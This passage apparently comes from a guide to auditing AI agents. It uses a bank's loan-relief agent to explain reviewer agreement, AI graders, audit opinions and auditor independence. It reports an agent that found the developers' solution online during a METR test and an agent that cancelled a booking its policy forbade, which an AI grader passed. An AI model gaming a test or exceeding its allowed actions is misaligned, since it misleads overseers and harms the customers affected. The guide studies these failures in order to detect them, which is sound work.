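An agent's output alone can be badly misleading. In its first study, METR excluded several runs after discovering that the agent had found the human developers' solution on the internet. Code from such a run may be excellent, but it isn't evidence that the agent can do the task.

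For the third criterion, the bank's auditor chooses the middle row. The officers have to see the decision, because some checks are compulsory only before a refusal, but they don't need the agent's account of how thorough it was. If she also wants their opinion of the agent's reasoning, she can reveal it after they have recorded a verdict and let them add a second one. If she keeps both verdicts, she can see how often the reasoning changed their minds.

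She also hides the borrower's name, the model's name, any automatic score, the other officer's verdict and what happened to the borrower afterwards, because these could bias the officers. An officer who knows that a borrower defaulted may look harder for fault, like a doctor who knows that a patient died. Similarly, Hisada and colleagues did not tell their reviewing doctors whether a criterion came from a translation, an AI draft or another doctor.

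Finally, the auditor mixes in ten extra traces from which she has deleted a required check. These don't count towards the result, but if an officer passes four of them, the true rate of inadequate checking is probably higher than the rate calculated from that officer's verdicts.

### Two hundred traces, each judged twice

The auditor draws 200 traces at random, and two officers judge each one separately.

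| | Officer B: adequate | Officer B: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A: adequate | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| Officer A: inadequate | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. That sounds good, but most traces are adequate, so two officers who handed out verdicts at random in these proportions would also agree often. Both would say "adequate" in 0.825 × 0.825, or 68.1%, of cases and "inadequate" in 0.175 × 0.175, or 3.1%, for a total of 71.1%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the officers covered:

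kappa = (0.85 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711) = 0.48

With 200 traces, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is roughly 0.31 to 0.65. Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. If half the traces had been inadequate and the officers had still agreed on 85%, kappa would have been 0.70. The auditor should therefore publish the whole table along with the statistic. The table shows that when Officer A found the checking inadequate, Officer B agreed in only 20 of 35 cases, or 57%. It also shows that neither officer was harsher overall, since the 30 disagreements split evenly.

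To settle the disputes, the third officer reads the 30 traces, mixed with 20 that the auditor drew at random from those on which the other two officers agreed. She doesn't know the earlier verdicts. She finds the checking inadequate in 12 of the 30. Together with the 20 traces that both other officers failed, that makes 32 failures out of 200, or 16%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 22%, entirely above the bank's limit of 10%.

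She also confirms the earlier verdict on all 20 agreed traces. This is only mildly reassuring, because by the formula for a sample with no errors, she could still disagree with up to 14% of the other agreed verdicts.

The result depends heavily on her reading of the disputed traces. The first two officers agreed on 20 failures, which is 10% and within the limit. If she had failed all 30 disputed traces, the rate would have been 25%. The auditor should report this range beside the 16% and look into why the officers disagreed. An oversight by one officer is easy to settle. If many disputes are about the same question, such as whether a check still counts after the agent has drafted its letter, the guidance is at fault and the officers should judge the affected traces again. Some disputes will be real differences of professional opinion, which a third vote doesn't remove.

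Officers could also settle disputes by discussing them. This would catch simple oversights quickly, but the most senior person may win because of their rank. If the auditor allows discussion, she should keep the original verdicts and calculate kappa from those, because discussion makes verdicts agree more.

More reviewers would make each verdict more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k reviewers from the reliability r of one:

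reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we treat kappa as the reliability of one officer, the average of three would have a reliability of 3 × 0.48 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.48), or about 0.73. The average of two would have a reliability of 0.65, and the bank would need five officers to pass 0.8. The bank's audit doesn't reach 0.73 because the third officer read only 50 of the 200 traces. At 12 minutes per trace, the first two officers spent 80 hours in total and she spent 10. Reading the rest would take her another 30 hours. That might be worthwhile if the bank planned to compensate individual borrowers based on the verdicts, but less so if it only wanted to estimate the failure rate.

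The formula assumes that the reviewers are equally good and make their mistakes independently. If all three officers trained at the same lender and learned to ignore the same warning sign, a third opinion adds much less.

### How far AI can do the reviewing

An AI reviewer could read all 40,000 of the bank's traces. Researchers usually test such reviewers by comparing their judgements with those of doctors. Much of this work uses HealthBench, in which an AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

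The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1. The F1 for each verdict is twice the number of cases where both sides gave it, divided by the sum of the number of times each side gave it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. For the bank's officers, F1 is 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57, for "inadequate" and 300 ÷ 330, or 0.91, for "adequate", so macro-F1 is 0.74. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one, so a grader can't score well by always giving the common verdict.

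*MeditronFO* (2026) reports a test on 29,511 HealthBench judgements that several doctors had also made. An open model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 for agreement with the doctors, who scored 0.672 for agreement with each other. A grader that reliably gives the most common opinion will agree with individual doctors more often than they agree among themselves, even on questions where the common opinion is wrong, so the model's higher score doesn't mean that it judges better than a doctor.

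In the study by Hisada and colleagues, two doctors agreed on 75.6% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro-F1 of 0.756. Nine AI graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851, but these scores aren't comparable with the doctors' because the graders were measured against the final answers that the team reached after settling the doctors' disagreements. Each doctor was measured only against the other, who may have made mistakes that the team later corrected.

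*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer design. Three senior doctors judged the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the AI grader's. The researchers compared each doctor with the other two, with a fourth doctor settling any disagreement between those two. The researchers would accept the AI grader if it did at least as well as the lower quartile of the doctors, or if its confidence interval included the doctors' average. A small sample makes the second condition too easy to meet, because it widens the interval.

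AI graders' verdicts vary between runs too. Hisada and colleagues had their main grader judge the same answers twice against the same criteria, and 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Graders also differ in strictness. According to *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than HealthBench's original grader on criteria for specific cases but stricter on general ones, so no single correction could make their scores comparable. An auditor who changes graders during an audit can't combine the two sets of results.

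A high detection rate may also reflect how the researchers chose the test cases. Zhu and colleagues checked 400 of their AI auditor's verdicts against the majority vote of three experts. The AI had marked 200 cases as failures and passed the other 200. The experts confirmed 152 of the marked failures and found six more among the passed cases, so the AI had caught 152 of 158 failures, or 96%. But it marks many kinds of failure in far fewer than half of cases. If it marked 50 of 1,000 cases, and its marks and passes were wrong as often as in the sample, 38 of the 50 would be real failures and it would have missed about 28 among the other 950. It would then have caught only about 57% of the failures.

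The bank's auditor would therefore need officers to read a random sample of the traces that an AI reviewer passes, as well as those it flags. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that automated checks clear low-risk answers and send uncertain ones to clinicians. The clinicians would also need to read a random sample of the cleared answers to estimate how many were wrong.

AI reviewers can also notice things that people miss. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised. The AI reviewers may have had an advantage, since their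 instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers made nearly nine on average, including minor ones.

The three AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers also shared 16 recurring weaknesses, such as losing track of long documents, unfamiliarity with a subfield's conventions and exaggerating small faults. A panel of AI reviewers therefore violates the Spearman–Brown formula's assumption of independence, and may be little better than a single AI reviewer. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can complement human reviewers but not replace them.

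How well an AI reviews an agent's work also depends on what it has to judge. The AI auditor built by Zhu and colleagues had an F1 of 0.97 when judging whether an agent's assigned specialty fitted the case, but 0.74 when judging whether the agent had made up a fact. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of models on tasks that call for judgement. The models did worse than people on one of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

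An AI reviewer that improves work overall can still make some of it worse. Huang and colleagues had models correct completed audit work. The most successful reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the share of work that met every criterion from 29% to 62%, but some pieces scored lower after an AI review.

### Auditing the AI reviewers

People who use AI agents to run audits also want evidence about those agents. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents suggest ways to attack a shopping assistant, flag its failures and draft the report. The researchers then interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI for online commerce. The practitioners wanted to know when someone had last updated the suggested attacks, why the system proposed them and whether they were becoming repetitive. They also worried that an AI auditor would have the same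 blind spots as the model it tests. One said the job had changed from attacking systems to managing "the red teaming agents".

Four people are too few to represent the profession, but their concern is sound. If the bank's failure rate falls from 16% to 9% in the next audit, the agent may have improved or the AI reviewer may have become more lenient. To tell these apart, the auditor can save the 200 traces with their settled verdicts and have each new version of the AI reviewer judge them again. If it now passes traces that the officers failed, the reviewer has changed. She should keep these traces from the reviewer's developers so that nobody can tune the reviewer to them.

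She should also record the AI reviewer's version and instructions, and choose a reviewer from a different model family than the agent's. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend using a different family because AI graders tend to give higher scores to answers like their own. AI graders also tend to score long answers higher.

### Objections to expert review, and replies

Reviewers may accept a confident explanation without checking it. Park and colleagues had 71 students test the shopping assistant with and without AI help. When the AI flagged a failure, the students recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted not spending "much time actually thinking about it". The researchers had no independent verdict to compare with the AI's, so the AI may well have been right in most of these cases. The students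 also had only 12 minutes for each half of the study, so paid experts might be more careful. The bank's auditor avoids much of the problem by having officers record a verdict before they see any explanation from the agent or an AI reviewer. She can then use the planted traces to tell whether the officers are really checking.

A harder problem is that the agent's written reasoning may not show what drove its action. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, some explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer, which is good reason to worry about this. An expert who reads that the agent refused a request because of missed payments can't tell whether it would have refused anyway. But she can check the tool records to see whether it looked up the payments, what the bank's system returned and whether the refusal letter matches, which is all the third criterion requires. To find out what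 caused a decision, the auditor needs a counterfactual test, and the experts can suggest which causes to try.

Some work is beyond the reviewer's skill. A hardship officer can judge a request for smaller instalments, but perhaps not the statistical forecast of income that an agent used to refuse it. The auditor can give the forecast to a statistician and the rest of the case to the officer. She can also ask an AI reviewer for evidence that a person can check. One AI reviewer in the study by Kim and colleagues criticised a paper's software for lacking a safeguard, quoted the relevant lines and reported a simple input that made the program fail. A scientist who would not have noticed the fault could still confirm it by running that input. Such evidence can confirm a fault but can't show that there are no others, so the auditor should state which parts of the work nobody on her panel could judge.

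Finally, expert assessment takes a lot of time. The scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues needed nearly ten minutes per criticism, and auditors spent more than 1,100 hours helping Huang and colleagues build and check their 90 tasks. Huang and colleagues also noticed that agents described at length how they had reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed, which made the agents' work slower to review.

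To save money, the bank could use a script to answer questions such as whether the agent queried the borrower's other accounts before a refusal, and keep the officers' time for judging whether it understood what it found. This would be better than having a second officer read only 60 of the 200 traces. That would cut 28 hours from the 80, but 140 verdicts would then rest on one person's opinion, and the margin of error on kappa would grow from about 0.17 to 0.31.

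## Reaching a conclusion when the evidence disagrees

The bank's auditor has found one serious error in 299 cases, a 5-point gap between names, and inadequate checking in 16% of traces. Someone would probably trust the agent after seeing only the error count, but not after reading only the officers' verdicts on its checking. The auditor has to reach one conclusion, which depends partly on how she combines the results.

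### Three ways to combine evidence

Auditors can use measurement to find cases and then ask experts to explain them. For example, the bank's auditor could give the officers the 34 requests that the agent granted only under the original name. This makes good use of the officers' time, but they see only the cases that the measurement picks out. If a script searches for missing account queries, the officers will never read a trace in which the agent ran the query and misread the answer.

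Researchers can also go back and forth between methods. *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain et al., 2010) describes a study of why people seek medical care, with 22 interviews and a survey of 911 people. Interviewees spoke of holding back to save scarce services, so the researchers expected survey respondents who thought that people misused services to seek care less often. The survey did not show this. When the researchers reread the interviews, they noticed that interviewees had criticised other patients' visits, not their own, and considered anxiety a good reason to go. The survey data then confirmed that anxiety about symptoms predicted seeking care.

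A second approach is to require each result to pass separately. The bank's protocol works this way, so a low error rate can't make up for poor checking. But a good agent also fails more often. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing them all. The auditor can reduce this problem by testing more cases.

The third approach is a weighted score. Suppose a bank compares two agents on five equally weighted qualities, each scored out of 100:

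| Quality | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 99 | 80 |
| Clear letters | 98 | 80 |
| Speed | 97 | 80 |
| Record keeping | 96 | 80 |
| Spotting urgent need | 20 | 80 |
| Average | 82 | 80 |

Agent A wins, although it misses four out of five borrowers who need urgent help. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can hide a failure like this. A system might get full marks for everything except one critical quality, where it gets zero. If that quality has a weight of 20%, the system still scores 80% and beats one that scores 79% on everything. Raising the weight to 50% doesn't solve the problem, because the same system would then score 50% and beat one that scores 49% on everything.

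Several recent methods try to fix the problem with averaging. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that one low score lowers the overall score more than it would in an ordinary average. Agent A's score would fall to 71, below Agent B's, but Agent A would still pass if the pass mark were 70. The method therefore adds rules that block an agent's release after a critical failure, whatever its score. It also marks an agent as incomplete when evidence on a required quality is missing.

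*AgentAudit* (2026) caps the total at 30 if any of three critical parts scores 29.9 or less. If spotting urgent need were one of those parts, Agent A's score of 20 for it would limit its total to 30. With a score of 30 for that part, the cap would not apply and the total would jump to 84. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) avoids that jump by capping the total at the lowest critical score, which would give Agent A 20. These fixes work because they restore the requirement that each critical part must pass.

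A score is still useful for ranking agents that have already passed every criterion, or for following one agent over time. Even then, somebody has to justify how it weighs one quality against another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that putting two scores on the same scale doesn't make five points on one worth five points on the other, and that whether anyone should accept such a trade is a separate question. For example, a legal research tool's skill with numbers doesn't make up for citing a source that nobody can find.

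### Finding out why two results conflict

When a measurement and a group of experts disagree, the measurement may be invalid, the experts may be wrong, or the two may concern different questions. Auditors can check each explanation with a different test.

| Possible explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is invalid | Apply it to cases whose right answer is certain | It passes bad work or fails good work |
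| The reviewers are wrong | Give the disputed cases to new reviewers who can't see the earlier verdicts, and include some planted faults | The new reviewers find the planted faults but reject the earlier verdicts |
| The two answer different questions | Ask the same reviewers the measure's exact question about the same cases | The disagreement disappears |

More than one explanation can be true. *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in Newcastle in which a welfare adviser visited people aged 60 and over and helped them claim benefits. Questionnaires on the health of the 126 participants showed almost no effect. But in interviews with 25 of them, the 14 who had gained money described large improvements, such as better food, easier travel and less worry.

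The researchers first looked for faults in each method. The interviewees were much like the other participants, but the trial was too small to detect modest effects, and many people had received the extra money for only a couple of months by the first follow-up. A later round of data confirmed both results. The researchers concluded that the results disagreed mainly because the questionnaires left out staying independent and coping with illness, which mattered a great deal to the interviewees. The results on physical health didn't conflict, because the interviewees had never expected money to cure them.

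Consistency doesn't show that a measure is valid. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents 2,160 times on customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. An AI grader read the transcripts, while the benchmark's own scoring compared the final database with the correct one. When the AI grader judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the AI grader passed the run.

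Two people separately labelled 120 of the runs, judging whether the agent had done the task, followed the policy and been right to change the database. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes, and the AI grader had passed at least ten of them. Giving the grader the policy made no difference. A stronger model passed six. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the database had changed when the task called for no change. But the rule used the benchmark's answer key, which a company wouldn't have for live requests. It would also pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking.

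A measure can also go wrong at several stages. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of an evaluation that loses 30% of its valid signal in task writing, 20% in simulation and 25% in grading. If the losses are independent, 42% of the signal remains. Auditors can rarely estimate these losses for their own tests, but they can check the tasks, the simulated systems and the grading separately.

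### A financial research agent

*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about companies from their official filings. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and comes from a public benchmark, as do the 27 questions used in the study. The researchers used 18 questions for development and kept nine for a final test.

They first ran the unchanged agent seven times on the 18 questions. The agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 scoring criteria, and one run cost 17% less than the one before. An automatic tool then read the traces, proposed one change at a time and kept each change that did well enough in a single run. One series of changes was meant to reduce cost and another to raise accuracy.

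The researchers wrote down their criteria for success before they opened the final test. Accuracy had to rise, with the 95% confidence interval for the change entirely above zero. A saving counted only if the whole interval for the new cost lay below 83% of the old cost, because identical runs had differed by up to that much.

The cheaper agent cost 34% as much as the original on the final test, with an interval of 22% to 58%, so the saving was real. Its accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points, which counted as noise under the rule, but the interval includes a loss of nearly nine points, so the result doesn't show that accuracy held up. The agent tuned for accuracy gained 14 points on the development questions but only 1.5 on the final test, with an interval from −5.3 to +7.2. Without the final test, the researchers could have reported a large improvement.

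The original agent attempted each of the nine questions three times and failed 20 of the 27 attempts. To find out why, the researchers sorted the tool's diagnoses by who would have to fix the fault, using categories fixed in advance. They attributed 13 failures to the agent's instructions, three to its tools and four to the model.

A panel of four AI models then read the 20 traces without seeing the diagnoses. They named the same fault as the tool in 75 of 80 comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other (112 of 120). But they blamed the model in 66 of 80 answers and the instructions in only one. Galeone and colleagues explain that the panel named whoever made the mistake, whereas their own categories are based on who should fix it. If an agent reads last year's filing because nobody told it to check the date, it is reasonable to blame either the model or the instructions.

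This explanation is less certain than it sounds, because the panel's instructions had defined the categories by who should fix the fault. The researchers ran a version of the right test by giving another reader their exact rule for separating faults in the instructions from faults in the model. The reader reached the same verdict in all eight cases where the rule applied.

The researchers also had to decide whether one of the questions was invalid. It asked for figures up to 28 February 2025 from a company that reports by calendar year, so the tool, one panel member and, for a while, the researchers themselves treated it as faulty. The question was hard but valid, because the figures belonged to another company that the first had agreed to buy. The filing containing them matched the reference answer except for one figure that the researchers couldn't reproduce, and the agent's own search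 had found that filing in one run.

This audit covered one agent and nine test questions, and its panel consisted of AI models, which may share blind spots that financial analysts don't have.

### An AI companion and its logs

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) compared users' opinions of an AI companion called Lita with the system's logs and source code. Nine of their colleagues had used Lita for about a month. It stored facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and notes on how Lita was changing. When a new observation or note repeated an old one, the software was supposed to merge the two and assign the result higher confidence.

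The store of facts worked and kept all 253 of them. The other two stores never merged anything because the software looked for shared words by splitting the text at spaces, and the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Confidence stayed at its starting value for all 586 entries. As the stores filled up, the software discarded the oldest entries, including 74% of the observations about users. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative user and 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

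On average, users rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%. They would notice when Lita remembered something but couldn't have known when it discarded an observation. Borrowers could likewise praise the payment-relief agent's letters without knowing that it had skipped a check.

Ikeda and Ishikawa classify each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and give a reason whenever they leave one unresolved. The logs support the claim that Lita remembered past conversations but contradict the claim that it built up its knowledge of users' interests as designed. Whether it understood those interests at all is unresolved, because it could still use the observations that survived. An auditor limited to pass or fail could not record the difference between evidence against a claim and a lack of evidence.

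The researchers also estimated how many of Lita's notes about itself would have merged if the software had worked. The estimate was 26% when an AI model judged which notes were redundant. Two people checked 100 pairs of notes and agreed hardly more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.02). Correcting the estimate with their judgements raised it to between 38% and 63%, depending on whose were used. New reviewers can settle a dispute only if the question is clear enough for them to agree on the answer.

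The researchers had built Lita themselves. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, they couldn't check whether the users who lost the most observations gave the lowest ratings.

### The bank's results together

The same three labels suit the bank's audit:

| Criterion | Result | 95% confidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in under 1% of cases | 0.33% | Up to 1.6% | Unresolved |
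| Name shifts the refusal rate by no more than 2 points | 5 points | 1.6 to 8.4 points | The name has an effect, but whether it exceeds the tolerance is unresolved |
| Inadequate checking in no more than 10% of traces | 16% | 11% to 22% | Contradicted |

The bank could average the results (99.7% of cases without a serious error, 95% for equal treatment and 84% for checking) and advertise a score of 93%.

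Two of the results seem incompatible. The agent granted one version of a request and refused the other in 48 of the 400 pairs. If every request had only one right answer, at least 48 of the 800 decisions, or 6%, would be wrong. Yet the auditor found a serious error in only 0.33% of cases.

To find out why, she removes the names from the 48 requests and asks the officers which decisions the policy allows. Suppose they find that the policy allows either decision in 43 requests, and that the wrong decision could have caused lasting harm in two of the other five. Two serious errors in 800 decisions is close to one in 299, although the agent may also have made the same mistake in both versions of some other requests. The error rate therefore concerns decisions that break the policy, while the name mostly matters where the policy leaves the agent a choice.

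The low error rate also seems to conflict with the officers' verdicts on checking. The auditor can complete each missing check from the bank's records and see whether the decision would change. If the decision would rarely change, the error rate and the verdicts are both right, but the agent still breaches the criterion.

### Whether the gap has a legitimate reason

Deciding whether the gap between names is acceptable requires normative review. Differences in income or debt can't explain the gap, since the auditor changed only the name, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If borrowers with certain names had repaid less often in the past, that would explain the agent's behaviour but not justify it, because the agent would be refusing one borrower on the record of others. The bank had also agreed before the test that names were irrelevant. It is hard to see what legitimate reason remains.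 The 2-point tolerance only allows for chance variation, so it doesn't make a smaller gap legitimate.

The auditor can establish that the name affects decisions, but only regulators and courts can rule on whether the bank has broken the law. Within the law, the bank's board should decide whether to keep using the agent, because the board answers for the consequences. The team that built the agent has too much at stake to decide. The debt charity and the borrowers who helped write the criteria should be able to respond to the findings before the board decides, though they can't overrule it.

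The board also has to decide how to close the gap. A more precise policy would leave the agent less choice, but someone would have to decide which borderline borrowers get relief. The auditor gives the board her separate list of cases where the policy itself seemed to cause harm, including those affected by the twelve-month income test.

### The four conclusions

Financial auditors choose among four standard conclusions. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor can give an unqualified opinion if she has followed the board's standards and concludes that the accounts as a whole are fair in all material respects. *AS 3105* covers the other three. A qualified opinion means the accounts are fair except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means they are not fair as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, usually because she couldn't get enough evidence.

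The choice depends on what is wrong and how far it spreads. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, sets it out in a grid:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

A problem is pervasive if the auditor judges that it isn't confined to particular items, or that it affects a substantial part of the accounts. It can also be pervasive if it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts.

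Other rules stop auditors from softening bad news. A qualified opinion under AS 3105 should contain the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" isn't forceful enough. An auditor who believes the accounts materially depart from accounting rules can't disclaim an opinion to avoid saying so. She also can't add a clean opinion on one part of the accounts to an adverse opinion on the whole. Under the Irish standard, if managers restrict the audit after it has begun in a way that is likely to affect the opinion, she must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she must normally tell the people who oversee them. If she can't get the evidence another way and the possible effects are material and pervasive, she must withdraw from the audit or, if she can't, disclaim an opinion. An AI company that withholds traces would be restricting the audit in the same way.

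ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, says that accountants use similar conclusions for other kinds of assurance, but that separate reports may be clearer when the subjects, users and criteria differ. The bank's three criteria concern one agent and one decision about whether to use it, so a single report makes sense.

The bank's auditor gives an adverse conclusion: "Because of the matters described below, the agent did not meet the agreed criteria as a whole." Inadequate checking clearly breaches its limit. At 16%, it would affect about 6,400 requests a year, and if it also occurs in every type of request, it is pervasive. A qualified conclusion would have to make an exception for all three criteria, which would leave nothing to approve.

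A qualified conclusion may be justified if the problem is narrower. Suppose nearly all the inadequate checks had involved self-employed borrowers, and larger tests had shown that serious errors and the gap between names were within their limits. The auditor could then conclude that the agent met the criteria for all borrowers except the self-employed, and the bank could send their requests to staff.

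The evidence supports an adverse conclusion better than a disclaimer. The rate is within the limit only if the checking was adequate in all 30 disputed traces, and the third officer found it inadequate in 12. Another auditor might still prefer a disclaimer, because the tests were too small to resolve two of the three criteria and the 16% depends on how the third officer judged the disputed traces. If those disputes are honest differences of professional opinion, the auditor may not have established a breach.

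### Recording dissent

Some members of the team may still disagree. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires auditors to keep evidence that contradicts their conclusion, and to record significant disagreements and the basis for resolving them. Anyone who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. Auditors must normally keep these records for seven years.

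Suppose one of the bank's officers thinks a check should count even if the agent made it after drafting its letter. The record should identify the traces she means and include her reasons, the auditor's reply and the effect on the result. If eight of the 32 failures were late checks, accepting them would lower the failure rate to 12%, with an interval of about 8% to 17%. It would then be unclear whether there was a breach, and the case for a disclaimer would be much stronger. The PCAOB's rule concerns the auditor's private files, but a disagreement that could change the conclusion should also appear in the published report.

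## Judging an audit that someone else has done

Borrowers, regulators and other banks will see only the published report on the payment-relief agent. They can't recheck the 299 cases or question the officers who read the traces, so they need other ways to decide how far to trust the auditor's conclusion.

### Questions to ask about an audit report

The companies that build the most capable AI models hold most of the data, logs and access that an evaluator needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that this lets them largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. A reader of an audit should therefore ask who paid for it, what the auditor could see, what she accepted without checking, what the company could remove from her report and which version of the system she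 tested.

Some evaluators answer most of these questions at the start of their reports. For example, METR (2026) included a note on independence in its September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model.

| Question | METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | Nobody; METR had an unpaid agreement |
| What could METR see? | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and the model itself for ten working days |
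| What did METR take on trust? | Most of the evidence, since it came from Anthropic and METR ran only a few tests of its own |
| What could Anthropic change? | It could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| Which version did METR test? | Mythos 5.1, before its release |

METR has one less reason to please Anthropic because the agreement is unpaid, but it still needs the company's permission to do another audit. Anthropic's right to edit the text is a bigger concern, because readers can't tell what the company changed. A report on an agent should identify the agent's instructions and tools as well as its model.

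### When auditors depend on their clients

The Enron scandal shows why these questions matter. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so an Andersen partner who challenged the accounts could have lost the firm both fees. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002 Andersen's audit business collapsed, and Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors.

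Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion was missing. EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank to confirm the money Wirecard supposedly held there.

An auditor can depend on its client for money, as Andersen did, or for evidence, as EY did. Even an unpaid auditor can depend on the client for evidence. METR tested Mythos 5.1 without pay but used mostly Anthropic's data.

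### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on what the auditor could see and what they had to assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier companies.

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best of current practice | A baseline for all frontier AI |
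| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | In the near term | The next goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet | Research and early trials |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet | Research and later trials |

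Suppose a company tells its auditor that it monitors everything its agents do inside the company. At AAL-1, she might have to accept this and concentrate on testing the model. At AAL-2, she could read the monitoring records and interview the staff who act on alerts. To rule out deception, she would also have to know that the company wasn't running other agents it had never mentioned. For that, she would probably need a reliable account of what all its computers were doing, which no auditor can get today.

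Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They also want companies to disclose their financial relationships with auditors, use standard contract terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before people move between jobs at AI companies and jobs at auditors. A company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

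Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, so their employers could benefit if more companies had to buy audits. The levels are still useful to readers who don't mistake them for safety ratings. A company that failed an AAL-2 audit might have more dangerous models than one that passed at AAL-1. An auditor with excellent access could also choose a poor test.

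### Grading an audit's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system being audited, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. Professional codes, by contrast, generally treat an auditor as either independent or not.

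| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | The agent |
| 1 | The company, through a second team in the same reporting line | The agent's provider or host, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation, which the company pays | The provider or host, but only before it commits the record to an outside witness |
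| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with an enforceable right of access | Nobody, unless they can break into protected hardware |

The grade for shared technology covers the underlying model, the data used to align it, its tools, its safety filters and the computers it runs on. An AI auditor that uses the same model as the agent gets a 0. A check that involves no AI model, such as a person redoing the work, can get a 3. If nobody knows whether the two systems share a component, the auditor should assume they do.

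The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, technology and evidence. If the bank pays its auditor, she gets a 2 for control. She gets a 3 for technology because hardship officers judged the traces, but only a 1 for evidence because the traces came from logs that the bank controls, so the overall grade is 1. If she had used an AI reviewer built on the agent's own model instead of the officers, the overall grade would be 0. To raise the evidence grade, the bank could send an outside party a digital fingerprint of each trace as soon as the agent finishes, so that anyone could detect later edits.

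Shared technology matters because systems with the same parts tend to miss the same faults. Suppose an agent and an AI auditor each miss 20% of forged payslips. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a forgery is:

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

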